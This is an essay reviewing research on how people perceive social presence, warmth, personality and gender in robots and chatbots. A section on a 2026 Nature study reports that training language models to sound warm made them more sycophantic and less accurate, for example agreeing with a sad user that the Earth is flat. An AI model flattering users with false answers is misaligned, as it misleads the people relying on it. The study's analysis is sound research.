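
Kun Xu had also worked with Matthew Lombard on the division of cues into primary and secondary, and Xu and colleagues regard their ranking as support for it. The ranking supports the general idea that some cues matter more than others, but it gives less support to the division itself. A humanlike shape, which Lombard and Xu class as primary, had the smallest effect on presence, while motion, which they class as secondary, had one of the largest. One possible explanation for the weak effect of appearance comes from a 1999 experiment with 48 people, in which a plain text box produced much stronger presence than an agent drawn as a stick figure. Xu and colleagues also mention the uncanny valley and the possibility that humanlike robots have lost their novelty.

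The studies' results differed far more than chance would produce. Xu and colleagues tested whether the participants' age or gender, the year of publication, the use of a student sample or the robot's physical presence explained the differences in the social presence results, but none did.

There is much more evidence on text chatbots. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 800 effects from 142 papers, with 41,642 participants. Making a chatbot more humanlike had an average effect of 0.36 (on a scale almost identical to *d*), with a plausible range of 0.27 to 0.44. This average combines perceptions of the chatbot with attitudes, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it does not estimate presence alone. The effect also varied with the type of response and the circumstances. The average is still a useful check on the robot studies, because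 Xu and colleagues used only peer-reviewed work, which tends to favour positive results. The chatbot meta-analysis included a search for unpublished research and found an effect of about the same size.

### Whether the robot has to be in the room

Robots are expensive, so researchers often show participants a video or a simulation of one. If a robot's body adds to the feeling that someone is there, those experiments will underestimate that feeling. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) used 34 studies to compare robots in the same room as the participant with robots of the same type on a screen or in virtual reality. Twelve of the studies measured how humanlike the robot seemed, 12 measured social presence and 10 measured engagement. None of these measures differed significantly between physical and virtual robots. The researchers conclude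 that robots on screens are a viable substitute, and that the type of robot "does not have an impact" on presence.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. After Esterwood and colleagues removed three outliers, their estimate for presence came from nine studies with 376 people. Converted to *d*, it was about 0.24, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.9 in that direction to 0.3 in the other. To show that a body makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide what effect is too small to matter, say 0.2, and find that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. The six-country experiment on trust in GPT-4o was precise enough to rule out an effect of 0.2, but this analysis can't rule out one more than four times as large.

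The interval is wide mostly because the nine studies disagree. If they had all been estimating the same effect, 376 people would have been enough to narrow it to about 0.2 on either side. An average near zero can also result from effects in opposite directions, and there is some evidence of that. Kwan Min Lee and his colleagues ran two experiments comparing a physical robot with a virtual version of it. According to Oh and colleagues, people felt more presence with the physical robot in the first experiment and less in the second, where the researchers restricted touching. Perhaps people expect a robot with a body to respond when they stroke it, and if it doesn't, they feel less presence than they would with a virtual one.

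However, Xu and colleagues seem to have recorded both experiments as positive effects in their meta-analysis, so one of the two reviews probably has the direction of the second result wrong.

Xu and colleagues distinguish having a body from being in the room, since a virtual agent can have a body on a screen. Neither changed how much cues affected social presence. Having a body didn't change their effect on trust either, but cues raised trust more when the robot was physically there. So a result about trust from an online video may not carry over to a robot in a hospital corridor.

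### Whether presence makes people like a machine

Researchers usually propose that a cue raises social presence, which then raises liking or trust. Oh and colleagues cite a study of an online shop in which people who felt more presence also trusted the site more and found it more enjoyable and useful. Researchers usually test this causal sequence with a mediation analysis, as Guingrich and Graziano did with Replika users.

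Suppose 200 people each book a room through a hotel's chatbot. Each person is randomly assigned a curt or chatty version, then rates social presence and liking from 1 to 7. The chatty version scores 0.5 points higher on presence (*a*). Among people who used the same version, those who rated presence one point higher rated liking 0.6 points higher (*b*). The chatty version also scores 0.3 points higher on liking, which is the total effect.

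indirect effect = *a* × *b* = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = 0.30 − 0.30 = 0

The usual interpretation is that people liked the chatty version better only because it gave them a stronger feeling that someone was there.

But the same numbers can arise when presence has no effect on liking. Suppose the chatty style separately raises the presence rating by 0.5 and the liking rating by 0.3. Suppose too that some of the 200 people are in a good mood or rate everything highly, which raises both of their ratings equally. If this generosity accounts for 60% of the variation in presence ratings among people who used the same version, someone who rates presence one point above average is typically 0.6 points more generous than average, and so also rates liking 0.6 points higher. The analysis again gives a *b* of 0.6, an indirect effect of 0.30 and a direct effect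 of zero.

Random assignment protects *a* and the total effect from confounding but, as in the Replika study, not *b*, because people weren't randomly assigned to feel presence. The risk is greatest when people rate presence and liking on the same questionnaire a minute apart, since their mood will affect both ratings. The two ratings may also overlap in content. More than twenty of the studies that Oh and colleagues reviewed measured presence with a scale based on Short, Williams and Christie's, which includes the pair "cold" and "warm". If a study uses this scale and finds that presence predicts how warm a chatbot seems, the result is partly due to measuring warmth twice.

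Measuring the outcome as behaviour, or a week later, would help, as would comparing several cues. If cues affected trust only through presence, then a cue's effect on trust, measured in standard deviations, could not be larger than its effect on presence. The figures from Xu and colleagues don't fit this well, because language had an effect of 0.46 on trust and 0.24 on presence. A robot that speaks politely or precisely may seem more reliable without seeming more present. But the two figures come from different sets of studies, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that cues affect trust only through presence.

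### A chatbot experiment repeated in Tilburg

Liebrecht and Van der Weegen (2019), in *Menselijke chatbots* ("Humanlike chatbots"), tested the causal explanation in customer service. Their 125 participants chatted with a travel company's chatbot, which either did or did not use a "conversational human voice", a style of writing that makes a company sound like a person. The brand was either familiar or unfamiliar. The human style increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand and made it seem warmer. The style didn't affect how competent the brand seemed, and these results didn't depend on whether the brand was familiar.

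With about 62 people for each style, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or more. In both meta-analyses, the typical effect of a more humanlike cue was about 0.35. An experiment of this size that finds such an effect will tend to overestimate it, as the original politeness experiment probably did for the same reason.

Researchers at Tilburg University have since run what they call a near-replication of the experiment, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), to test whether the findings still held after rapid changes in chatbot technology. They replicated the results in part, with generally smaller effects. The human style again increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand. This time it had no significant total effect on warmth. It also had none on competence, and brand familiarity again made no difference.

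Heyselaar's novelty account would predict smaller effects now, because a chatbot that wrote like a person was more unusual in 2019. But the first estimates came from a small sample, so they would probably have shrunk anyway. Separating the two explanations would take a series of large experiments over several years.

The total effect is the most trustworthy number in the analysis because it rests on random assignment, and in the repetition it no longer showed that the human style makes a chatbot seem warmer. The link from style to presence also rests on random assignment, and it held up. Presence itself was not randomly assigned, so the link from presence to brand attitude is a *b* like the one in the hotel example. People who already liked the brand, or who were enjoying themselves, may have given higher ratings to both presence and the brand.

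## Warmth: judging a machine's intentions

The Tilburg researchers measured warmth and competence because many psychologists think people judge one another mainly on these two dimensions. Susan Fiske, a social psychologist at Princeton University, and her colleagues developed this idea into the *stereotype content model*. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, 2006) relates warmth to a person's perceived intentions, and counts friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality as warm traits. Competence concerns perceived ability, including intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy. Someone who meets a stranger needs to know first whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions.

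According to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, people see those whose goals match their own as warm, and those with status and autonomy as competent. A rival may therefore seem colder than a teammate, even if the rival is polite and the teammate is blunt.

### Style, care and closeness

The model is harder to apply to a machine, which may not have intentions. Tomas, whose father has dementia, asks a chatbot how to persuade him to stop driving. It replies, "That sounds so hard, and he's lucky to have you," and then gives some advice. If Tomas calls the chatbot warm, he may be describing its *style*, as he might describe a form letter from his bank. He may mean that the chatbot *cares* what happens to him and his father. Or he may be describing his own feeling of *closeness*, because he now feels less alone with the problem.

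A warm style, caring about someone and a feeling of closeness can each occur without the others. A gruff doctor may care a great deal about her patients, and readers feel close to novelists who died before they were born. People who say a chatbot sounds warm are giving an impression, but those who say it cares may be stating a considered belief. The closeness Tomas feels is his own emotion rather than a judgement of the machine.

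Some definitions of warmth combine people's responses to a machine with their judgment of its intentions. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior* defines warmth as employees' emotional and cognitive response to an AI's empathic expressions, including their view of its good intentions. Under that definition, a warmth score could rise because an employee felt better or because they thought the AI meant well.

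### What the warmth scales ask

Most studies measure warmth with a list of adjectives. In 2009, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaires, which measure how humanlike, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. They have no warmth scale, and likeability is the closest measure. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which Colleen Carpinella and her colleagues published in 2017, has scales for warmth, competence and discomfort.

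| Scale | Adjectives | What they ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Fiske's warmth scale, in a robot study | Friendly, warm, good-natured, well-intentioned, sincere | Manner and intentions |
| Godspeed, likeability | Liked, friendly, kind, pleasant, nice | Manner, intentions and the rater's own liking |
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale, warmth | Happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional | Mostly whether the robot has feelings |

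*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, the robot study in the first row, left out Fiske's sixth adjective, "trustworthy", to avoid overlap with its measure of trust. Answers to the other five were highly consistent (a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), so people who found the robot friendly usually called it well-intentioned too. They may have inferred good intentions from a friendly manner or seen no difference between the two words when applied to a machine, and an average of the five answers can't distinguish these explanations.

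The Robotic Social Attributes Scale is further from Fiske's idea. A robot could be happy, emotional and organic and still intend to harm its owner, and only "compassionate" clearly concerns its intentions toward others. The scale is closer to the *experience* dimension of mind. If a robot scores higher after a redesign, people may think it has more feeling without thinking its intentions toward them are any better.

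### Whose side the machine is on

People can judge a machine's intentions in a more limited sense, by asking whose interests it serves. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies of how people see AI systems, including smart vacuum cleaners, virtual assistants, chess programs and video recommenders. People saw a system as warmer when its interests aligned with those of humans, and as more competent when it operated independently of human oversight. The stereotype content model makes similar predictions about how we judge people.

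Judging warmth by intentions also explains how someone can sensibly rate a vacuum cleaner for warmth. She can think it shares her goal of a clean floor without thinking it loves her. A video recommender that tries to keep her watching until two in the morning is less clearly on her side. When she rates the recommender, she may be judging the company that runs it, and the rating doesn't separate the two.

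Warmth ratings also provide information that performance scores don't. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, trained AI agents to play Coins, a two-player game in which a player can gain at the other's expense by taking coins of the other's colour. Human players' impressions of the agents' warmth and competence helped predict which agents they preferred, beyond what the scores predicted.

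High warmth ratings are harder to interpret for chatbots. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, found that people rated language models as significantly more competent than other humans, with no significant difference in warmth. If the warmth ratings express beliefs about intentions, people think a chatbot is as well-intentioned toward them as another person is. If they describe style, the result is unremarkable, since chatbots are more consistently polite than many people.

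### A toddler and a shrewd executive

A description alone can change how people rate a machine. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they believed was an AI agent, though a hidden person typed its replies. Before the chat, each participant read a short description of the agent. One compared it to a toddler, which other people had rated as warm but not competent, and another to a shrewd executive, which they had rated as competent but not warm. The people typing did not know which description a participant had read.

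Participants who read a warm description viewed the agent more positively, talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it. Descriptions that suggested high competence had the opposite effect. People who expected less competence found the agent more usable and were more inclined to adopt it, although a person of ordinary ability played the agent in every version.

Khadpe and colleagues explain this with two older theories. People saw the warmth they expected (*assimilation*), but they judged competence against what the description had led them to expect and were disappointed (*contrast*). Perhaps the two differ because competence is easier to check. People can tell whether an agent found a suitable package, but they can read "Here are three options" as kind or curt.

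The operators didn't know the descriptions, but the conversations could still have differed. Participants who expected a friendly agent may have written in a friendlier way and received friendlier answers from the human operators, so some of the warmth they perceived may have been real.

In another of their studies, potential users were most drawn to agents whose descriptions suggested high warmth and high competence. A company that promises a brilliant assistant may therefore attract people who soon stop using it. Khadpe and colleagues see a similar pattern in two Microsoft chatbots that used the same underlying technology. The company described Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear", and it gained millions of users. It described Tay as an AI with "no chill", and withdrew it after trolls began using it. They concede that the descriptions can't fully explain the difference, and the two chatbots were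 also released to very different publics.

### A human face for an energy drink

For *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* (2024), Tsai and Chuan built four versions of a Red Bull chatbot for Taiwan and, in late 2019, randomly assigned 168 people to chat with one of them for at least three minutes. Two versions had a human name, Xiao-Luo, and a picture of a human face. The other two called themselves the Red Bull chatbot and had a picture of the product. Within each pair, one version asked how the person's day was going, used emojis and memes, and blamed its misunderstandings on needing a Red Bull. The other was friendly but plain, and answered enthusiasm with "great".

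The warmth questionnaire included "The virtual agent is warm" and "The virtual agent is friendly", so it mostly concerned style. Chattier versions of the chatbot averaged 4.86 out of 7 and plain ones 4.30. Versions with a human name and face averaged 3.83, against 5.33 for those without. This effect was much larger than that of chattiness, exceeded the standard deviation, and was the opposite of what Tsai and Chuan had predicted. Chattiness raised warmth ratings only for the chatbot with a face, from 3.09 to 4.46.

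Expectations could explain this pattern. A face and a name suggest a person, so a reply of just "great" seems cold, while the same reply seems normal from a picture of a drink. But the experiment used only one human character and one brand, and people more familiar with Red Bull gave higher warmth ratings, so the 5.33 rating may partly reflect affection for the drink.

*Calm beats cute*, a study of robots that help people with breathing exercises, found that people gave a machine-like robot an average warmth rating of 2.35, compared with about 4 for two humanoid versions and an animal-like one. The animal-like robot scored as high as the humanoids, so a robot doesn't have to resemble a person to seem warm.

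### Feeling understood

*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Alessia Telari and her colleagues in Italy that measured how close people felt to a machine as well as how warm it seemed. In the first, 163 people typed to a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers had instructed one version to be warm and empathetic and another to be factual and avoid emotional language, and they left a third at its default. People felt closer to the warm version, were more satisfied with the conversation, and credited it with more capacity for emotion. They responded to the default version much as they did to the factual one.

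In the second experiment, 158 people talked with a chatbot that asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from an exercise psychologists use to make strangers feel close. Its replies were again either warm or factual, and this style mattered more than the questions. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. People who were asked them disclosed more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive to them, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. This sense of responsiveness, which psychologists call *perceived partner responsiveness*, plays a large part in closeness between people.

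Telari and her colleagues randomly assigned the warm style, so the evidence that it affected closeness in a single short chat is fairly strong. The evidence that disclosure affected closeness through responsiveness is weaker, for the same reason as in the earlier mediation analyses.

People can also feel understood by a chatbot without believing that it understands them, just as they can say a song understands them without meaning it literally.

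### A warmer tone and more wrong answers

Among people, a considerate manner is some evidence of good intentions, so we naturally trust a kind voice a little more. Whether it is wise to trust a kind chatbot more depends partly on how its developers made it kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly without changing their content, and trained five language models further on the rewritten replies. The training increased expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal language and remarks that validate the user's feelings.

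In the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions, but they trained and measured it as style. Their main measure used an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how much more likely a reply was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the models' replies warmer after training.

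The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers. The original versions got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse, especially when the user also said something personal or mistaken.

| What the user wrote | Extra wrong answers from the warm models (percentage points) |
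|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, an emotion and a wrong belief | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right. In a more dangerous example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, a warm model entertained the myth that coughing can help during a heart attack.

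The abstract says errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points. That range presumably describes particular models and situations, since the average increase on each of the four kinds of question was below 9 points.

Further tests support the view that warmth was responsible. When three of the models were instead trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, they did about as well as before or better. The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

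The researchers checked only 50 of GPT-4o's rewritten replies against the originals, so it may have introduced some errors that they missed. All five models also date from 2024, and a developer might avoid the problem in a current model by training it on examples of kind but frank disagreement, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. The study shows that a developer can make a model warmer and less accurate at the same time, but it doesn't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate than a cold one.

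The study also didn't test whether users believed the wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues found that an approving chatbot was no more persuasive in a warm style than in a neutral one. If that holds for factual questions, the danger is mainly that a warm model gives people more wrong answers, not that its warmth makes them believe those answers. Either way, Tomas can't use the kindness of a reply about his father's medicines to judge whether the dose is right.

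### Closeness and attachment

People who use chatbots heavily can feel much closer to them than an eight-minute experiment would suggest. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who had used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 on average, and ChatGPT users at 2.4. But only 27% of Replika users and 9% of ChatGPT users thought that any AI was already sentient.

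The interviews show the same gap between feeling and belief. A man who called himself "married" to his Replika also described their shared world as "make-believe". A ChatGPT user who doubted that it was alive said that deleting it would feel like "killing it". Manoli and colleagues call this *bounded personhood*, meaning deep attachment to something whose "real" human qualities the person denies or doubts. About half of the Replika users they interviewed, however, attributed genuine humanlike qualities to it.

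Psychologists use *attachment* more strictly than Manoli and colleagues do, for a bond like a small child's with a parent. *Human-AI attachment* lists the classic signs: the person tries to be near the other, is distressed by separation, turns to the other for comfort (a *safe haven*), and draws enough security from the bond to explore (a *secure base*). According to Harvard D3's summary, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School thinks users of AI companions show all four, and cites a study of 14 Replika users.

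Some of Manoli's interviewees fit this description. A young man who had moved alone to a new city confided in ChatGPT as he might in a counsellor. A woman was "heartbroken" when her Replika said it wanted a week or two away from her, and she begged it to forgive her. She then erased the conversation from its memory, a kind of control that children don't have over their parents. It is less clear that the chatbots provided a secure base. Some users said that their chatbot had improved their confidence and social skills, but one man stopped looking for human partners as soon as he started using Replika.

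Interviews with people who volunteered to talk about their chatbots can show that such bonds exist, but not how common they are. In *Investigating user perceptions of commercial virtual assistants*, 18 of 26 users of voice assistants reported no emotional attachment to them. Most of the Replika users who answered Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up survey had stopped using the chatbot.

Larger studies do little to settle the matter. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI, and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six. Yan chose and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might grade them differently, but many are clearly limited because they surveyed people only once. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app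 use on users' attachment emotions*, for example, found that Chinese users who opened their companion app more often were more attached to it. Frequent use may create attachment, but people also use something more when they are already attached to it.

Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* counts any emotional bond that develops through repeated interaction as attachment, and most of the Replika users meet that definition. Other writers treat a strong bond as a kind of addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Attachment in the classic sense isn't a disorder, since most children have it.

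How people react to losing a chatbot may be a better test of attachment than how they use it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for a time because users complained. Their complaints look like distress at separation, but people also complain about changes to ordinary software such as email. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. Researchers could follow users from their first week and see whether an equally capable and equally kind replacement comforts them after they lose the original. If it didn't, that would be much better evidence of attachment than a high score for love.

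## Personality and gender: reading a character from words and voices

*Attributed personality* is the stable character that a user reads into a machine. Users can form this impression whether or not the machine has a personality of its own. A driver who calls her satnav bossy, for example, is describing its manner, which she expects to be the same tomorrow. If she called it kind, she would be judging its intentions.

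Some researchers test whether a language model has a personality by giving it the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, did this to check whether OpenAI's GPT-5 took on the personality they had instructed it to have. When told to behave like an extravert, it scored the maximum of 5 for extraversion all 20 times, and when told to behave like an introvert, it averaged 1.13. So one program can produce either character, depending on a few paragraphs of instructions. As Eder and colleagues acknowledge, the scores don't show that the people who chatted with it perceived the intended personality.

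In *How Real Are Computer Personalities*, Moon and Nass (1996) took a third approach, using a "psychological" criterion under which a computer's personality is real if people respond to it as they tend to respond to a human one. This criterion is useful for learning about users, but meeting it would not show that the computer has a personality. Readers detest the villain of a novel much as they would detest a real person, even though the villain is fictional.

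### Commands and suggestions on a plain screen

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues looked for the smallest set of cues that would give a computer a personality. They chose a single dimension of personality, from dominant (self-confident, assertive, inclined to lead) to submissive (self-doubting, passive, inclined to follow).

The researchers used a standard test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, and randomly assigned half of each type to a dominant computer and half to a submissive one. Everyone worked on the desert survival problem, which the teammate experiment also used. The dominant computer wrote in assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive computer wrote in questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. The dominant computer might tell a participant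 to move the flashlight up the list, while the submissive one might ask whether the flashlight should perhaps go a little higher. Both computers gave the same information, and the researchers scripted every reply in advance. Participants gave their ratings on paper, so they did not enter them on the computer they were judging.

Participants recognised the personalities easily. The published statistics imply that the dominant computer seemed more dominant by about *d* = 1.2 and the submissive one more submissive by about 1.4. The researchers then compared participants whose computer had a personality like their own with those whose computer had the opposite personality.

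| What participants rated | Advantage of a similar computer (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Affiliation (how warm or hostile the computer seemed) | 0.6 |
| The computer's competence | 1.0 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.7 |
| Satisfaction with their own performance | 0.9 |

All four results fit *similarity-attraction*, the tendency to like people who resemble oneself. But with 24 people on each side of the comparison, a result needed a *d* of about 0.58 or more to be significant, so the affiliation result barely qualified and the true effects are probably smaller than the table suggests. Nass and colleagues also concluded that the style of the text affected perceived dominance but not perceived competence or affiliation. The sample was too small to rule out an effect on competence or affiliation, and the two computers differed by about 0.3 on both.

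Nass and colleagues write that participants "preferred" the computer whose personality was similar to their own, but each participant used only one computer, so nobody chose between them. The ratings may also reflect a taste in writing style. Someone who writes curt emails may like to receive them, and may find "perhaps the flashlight could go higher" tiresome without seeing a submissive character in it.

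A follow-up experiment counts somewhat against that simpler explanation. In *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, Moon and Nass (1996) had 44 dominant and 44 submissive people work for two rounds with a text-based computer whose personality either stayed the same or changed between rounds. They based their prediction on research suggesting that we warm more to people who become like us than to people who were like us all along.

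The computer that became similar to its user scored higher on all four measures than the one that was similar throughout. For usefulness, it averaged 7.2 against 6.0. If participants had been judging only the wording, they should have preferred two rounds of the style they liked to one. But the same figures fit poorly with similarity-attraction. The computer that was similar throughout did only slightly better on three measures than one that began similar and became different, and it did worse on social attraction (5.1 against 5.9). The short paper gives no scores for the computer that was different throughout, which would have been the most direct comparison. Each condition also had only 22 people.

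Later studies give the idea some support. Eder and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruijten in which people ranked restaurants online with help from a dominant or submissive system. Participants rated the system more positively when its personality matched their own, but the match didn't make it more persuasive.

### The personality of a synthetic voice

In 2001 Nass and Kwan Min Lee ran the test with synthetic speech instead of text. Extraverted and introverted participants visited a bookselling website and listened to book reviews. The researchers adjusted settings such as the voice's speed and pitch range to make it sound extraverted or introverted. Participants recognised the voice's personality, and when that personality resembled their own, they thought better of the voice, the review and the reviewer. Yet the synthetic voice carried no information about the person who had written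 the review.

A second experiment, set in an online auction, varied the personality of both the text and the voice. The first result held, and people also responded better when the voice and text matched each other. This second effect does not depend on similarity to the user, who can dislike a cheerful voice reading a shy description without resembling either. A mismatch may seem insincere, as it might in a salesman, or may just be harder to listen to.

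### Male and female voices

The 1995 experiment used a personality test that Sandra Bem had designed to measure masculinity and femininity. Men are stereotyped as dominant, so a computer that gives orders may suggest a gender, though a recorded voice does so more directly.

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether 40 people would apply three gender stereotypes to talking computers. They removed every suggestion of gender except the voice and did not mislead participants about where the voices came from. Participants applied all three stereotypes. They rated a female-voiced tutor as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced tutor as more knowledgeable about computers. According to Nass and Moon's later review, they also found praise from a male-voiced computer more compelling, and thought a female-voiced computer that evaluated the tutor was less friendly than a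 male-voiced one that made identical comments.

*The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* reports that participants denied being influenced by the voice's gender or holding such stereotypes. These denials are weak evidence, since few people admit to gender stereotypes about human beings either. The experiment was also small. Even a simple comparison of two groups of 20 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

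In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou (2024) tried a modern version with 85 students in California. A "TutorBot" taught them ten facts about love and relationships and ten about computers, such as how a keyboard registers a key press. Each student heard a male voice on one subject and a female voice on the other. Half the students heard American accents and half heard Castilian Spanish accents. After each lesson they took a short memory test and rated the tutor from 0 to 100 for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability.

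The voice's gender had no significant effect on any rating or on how much students remembered. Students rated the Spanish-accented tutors as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful, by roughly half a standard deviation, but remembered just as much from them. The accent's effect on ratings shows that students were attending to the voice even though the words also appeared on the screen, which makes the lack of a significant gender effect more informative.

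Jones and Zellou's results don't show that the stereotype has gone. Based on their figures, tutors whose voice fitted the stereotype for their subject scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for competence and helpfulness than tutors whose voice went against it. Neither difference was significant, but the data are compatible with a medium effect of 0.6 on both. For knowledge, the rating closest to the 1997 result, the difference was almost zero. Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed since the 1990s, but they also cite a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which participants found a female-voiced assistant more likeable and less competent than a male-voiced one. The stereotype may have weakened, or it may depend on the task, and a study of 85 students is too small to tell which.

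*Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) reports that about 70% of voice assistants offer only a female voice. Critics worry that this teaches people to associate women with assistant roles. The paper also notes that listeners don't always regard a female-voiced assistant as female, and sometimes call it neutral or something else. But *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) cites research in which people assigned a male or female gender even to ambiguous voices. The findings may differ because the listeners were answering different questions. Someone may say that a voice sounds like a woman's and also that Alexa isn't a woman, and the second answer is closer to what they believe on reflection.

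Removing gender may have a drawback for manufacturers. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) describes a Stanford study that asked people about an autonomous vehicle called "Miuu" and found that they felt less attached to technology without a gender. Text chatbots can seem gendered too, and Baxter (2018) notes that a hair bow or a black hat in a chatbot's picture can be enough to suggest a gender.

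### Alex, Pat and the mirrored personality

The 1995 computers each had one of two personalities, but a language model can imitate any profile a researcher describes. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) used this ability in three experiments, reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, chatted by text with two chatbots, Alex and Pat, which ran on the same model with different instructions.

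The researchers measured *affiliation* with six statements, including "I felt that we are similar" and "I would chat with them again". Participants rated each statement from −2 to +2.

In the first experiment, one version of GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and the other a person without anxiety. Overall, the 89 people in the final sample felt more affiliation with the calm chatbot (0.61 against −0.20). The more anxious participants were, the more affiliation they felt with the anxious chatbot (a correlation of 0.30), but their anxiety was not significantly related to how they felt about the calm one. Participants completed the anxiety questionnaire after the chats, so talking to the anxious chatbot could have influenced their answers.

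The second experiment compared extraverted and introverted versions of GPT-4 with 97 people. More extraverted participants felt more affiliation with the extraverted chatbot (0.28). Participants' extraversion was almost unrelated to how they felt about the introverted chatbot (0.02), so introverts did not favour a chatbot like themselves. The experiment therefore found only half of the similarity-attraction pattern seen in the 1995 experiment.

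The third experiment, which the researchers preregistered, used GPT-4.1 and 100 people. This time participants filled in a personality questionnaire first. It covered the *Big Five*, the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Castiello and colleagues gave each person an average score for each trait, from −2 to +2. One chatbot received the person's own profile (the mirror), and the other received the same profile with every sign reversed (the inverse). In the paper's example, the scores in the order above are:

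mirror = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2)

inverse = −1 × mirror = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2)

This participant is very open to new ideas, fairly conscientious, neither extraverted nor introverted, a little disagreeable and very calm. Her inverse is conventional, rather careless, more agreeable than she is and very anxious, but exactly as extraverted, because reversing zero changes nothing. To measure how far apart the two chatbots are, the researchers square the difference on each trait and add the results:

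distance = 4² + 2² + 0² + (−2)² + (−4)² = 40

The largest possible distance is 80. Somebody who scored zero on every trait would meet two identical chatbots.

Participants felt more affiliation with the mirror than with the inverse (*d* = 0.57), and 64% rated it higher. The preference was stronger when the two differed more. Participants also wrote more positive and fewer negative messages to the mirror. This measures behaviour rather than impressions, but people may just answer cheerful messages cheerfully.

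### Similarity or good company

The mirror chatbot was usually more pleasant to talk to, as well as more like the participant. In their published instructions, Castiello and colleagues told the model to be "warm, friendly, and cooperative" if its agreeableness score was high and sceptical, critical or blunt if it was low. The model was to use anxious language if its neuroticism score was high and calm language if it was low. An agreeable, calm participant therefore met one warm, steady chatbot and one that was blunt and nervous, and most people would prefer the first whatever their own personality.

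The results fit this explanation quite well. The mirror's messages were much more positive than the inverse's (*d* = 1.0), and in an exploratory analysis agreeable and extraverted people were the most likely to favour the mirror. The distance result also fits. Because the inverse is always the exact opposite of the mirror, distance depends only on how pronounced the participant's own personality is. People with more pronounced personalities rated the mirror higher, but they didn't rate the inverse any lower. If people disliked a character for being unlike them, those with more pronounced personalities should have rated the inverse lower.

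A better test would give each mirror chatbot to a second participant with a different personality. If that participant liked it as much as the person it mirrored did, similarity would not explain the preference.

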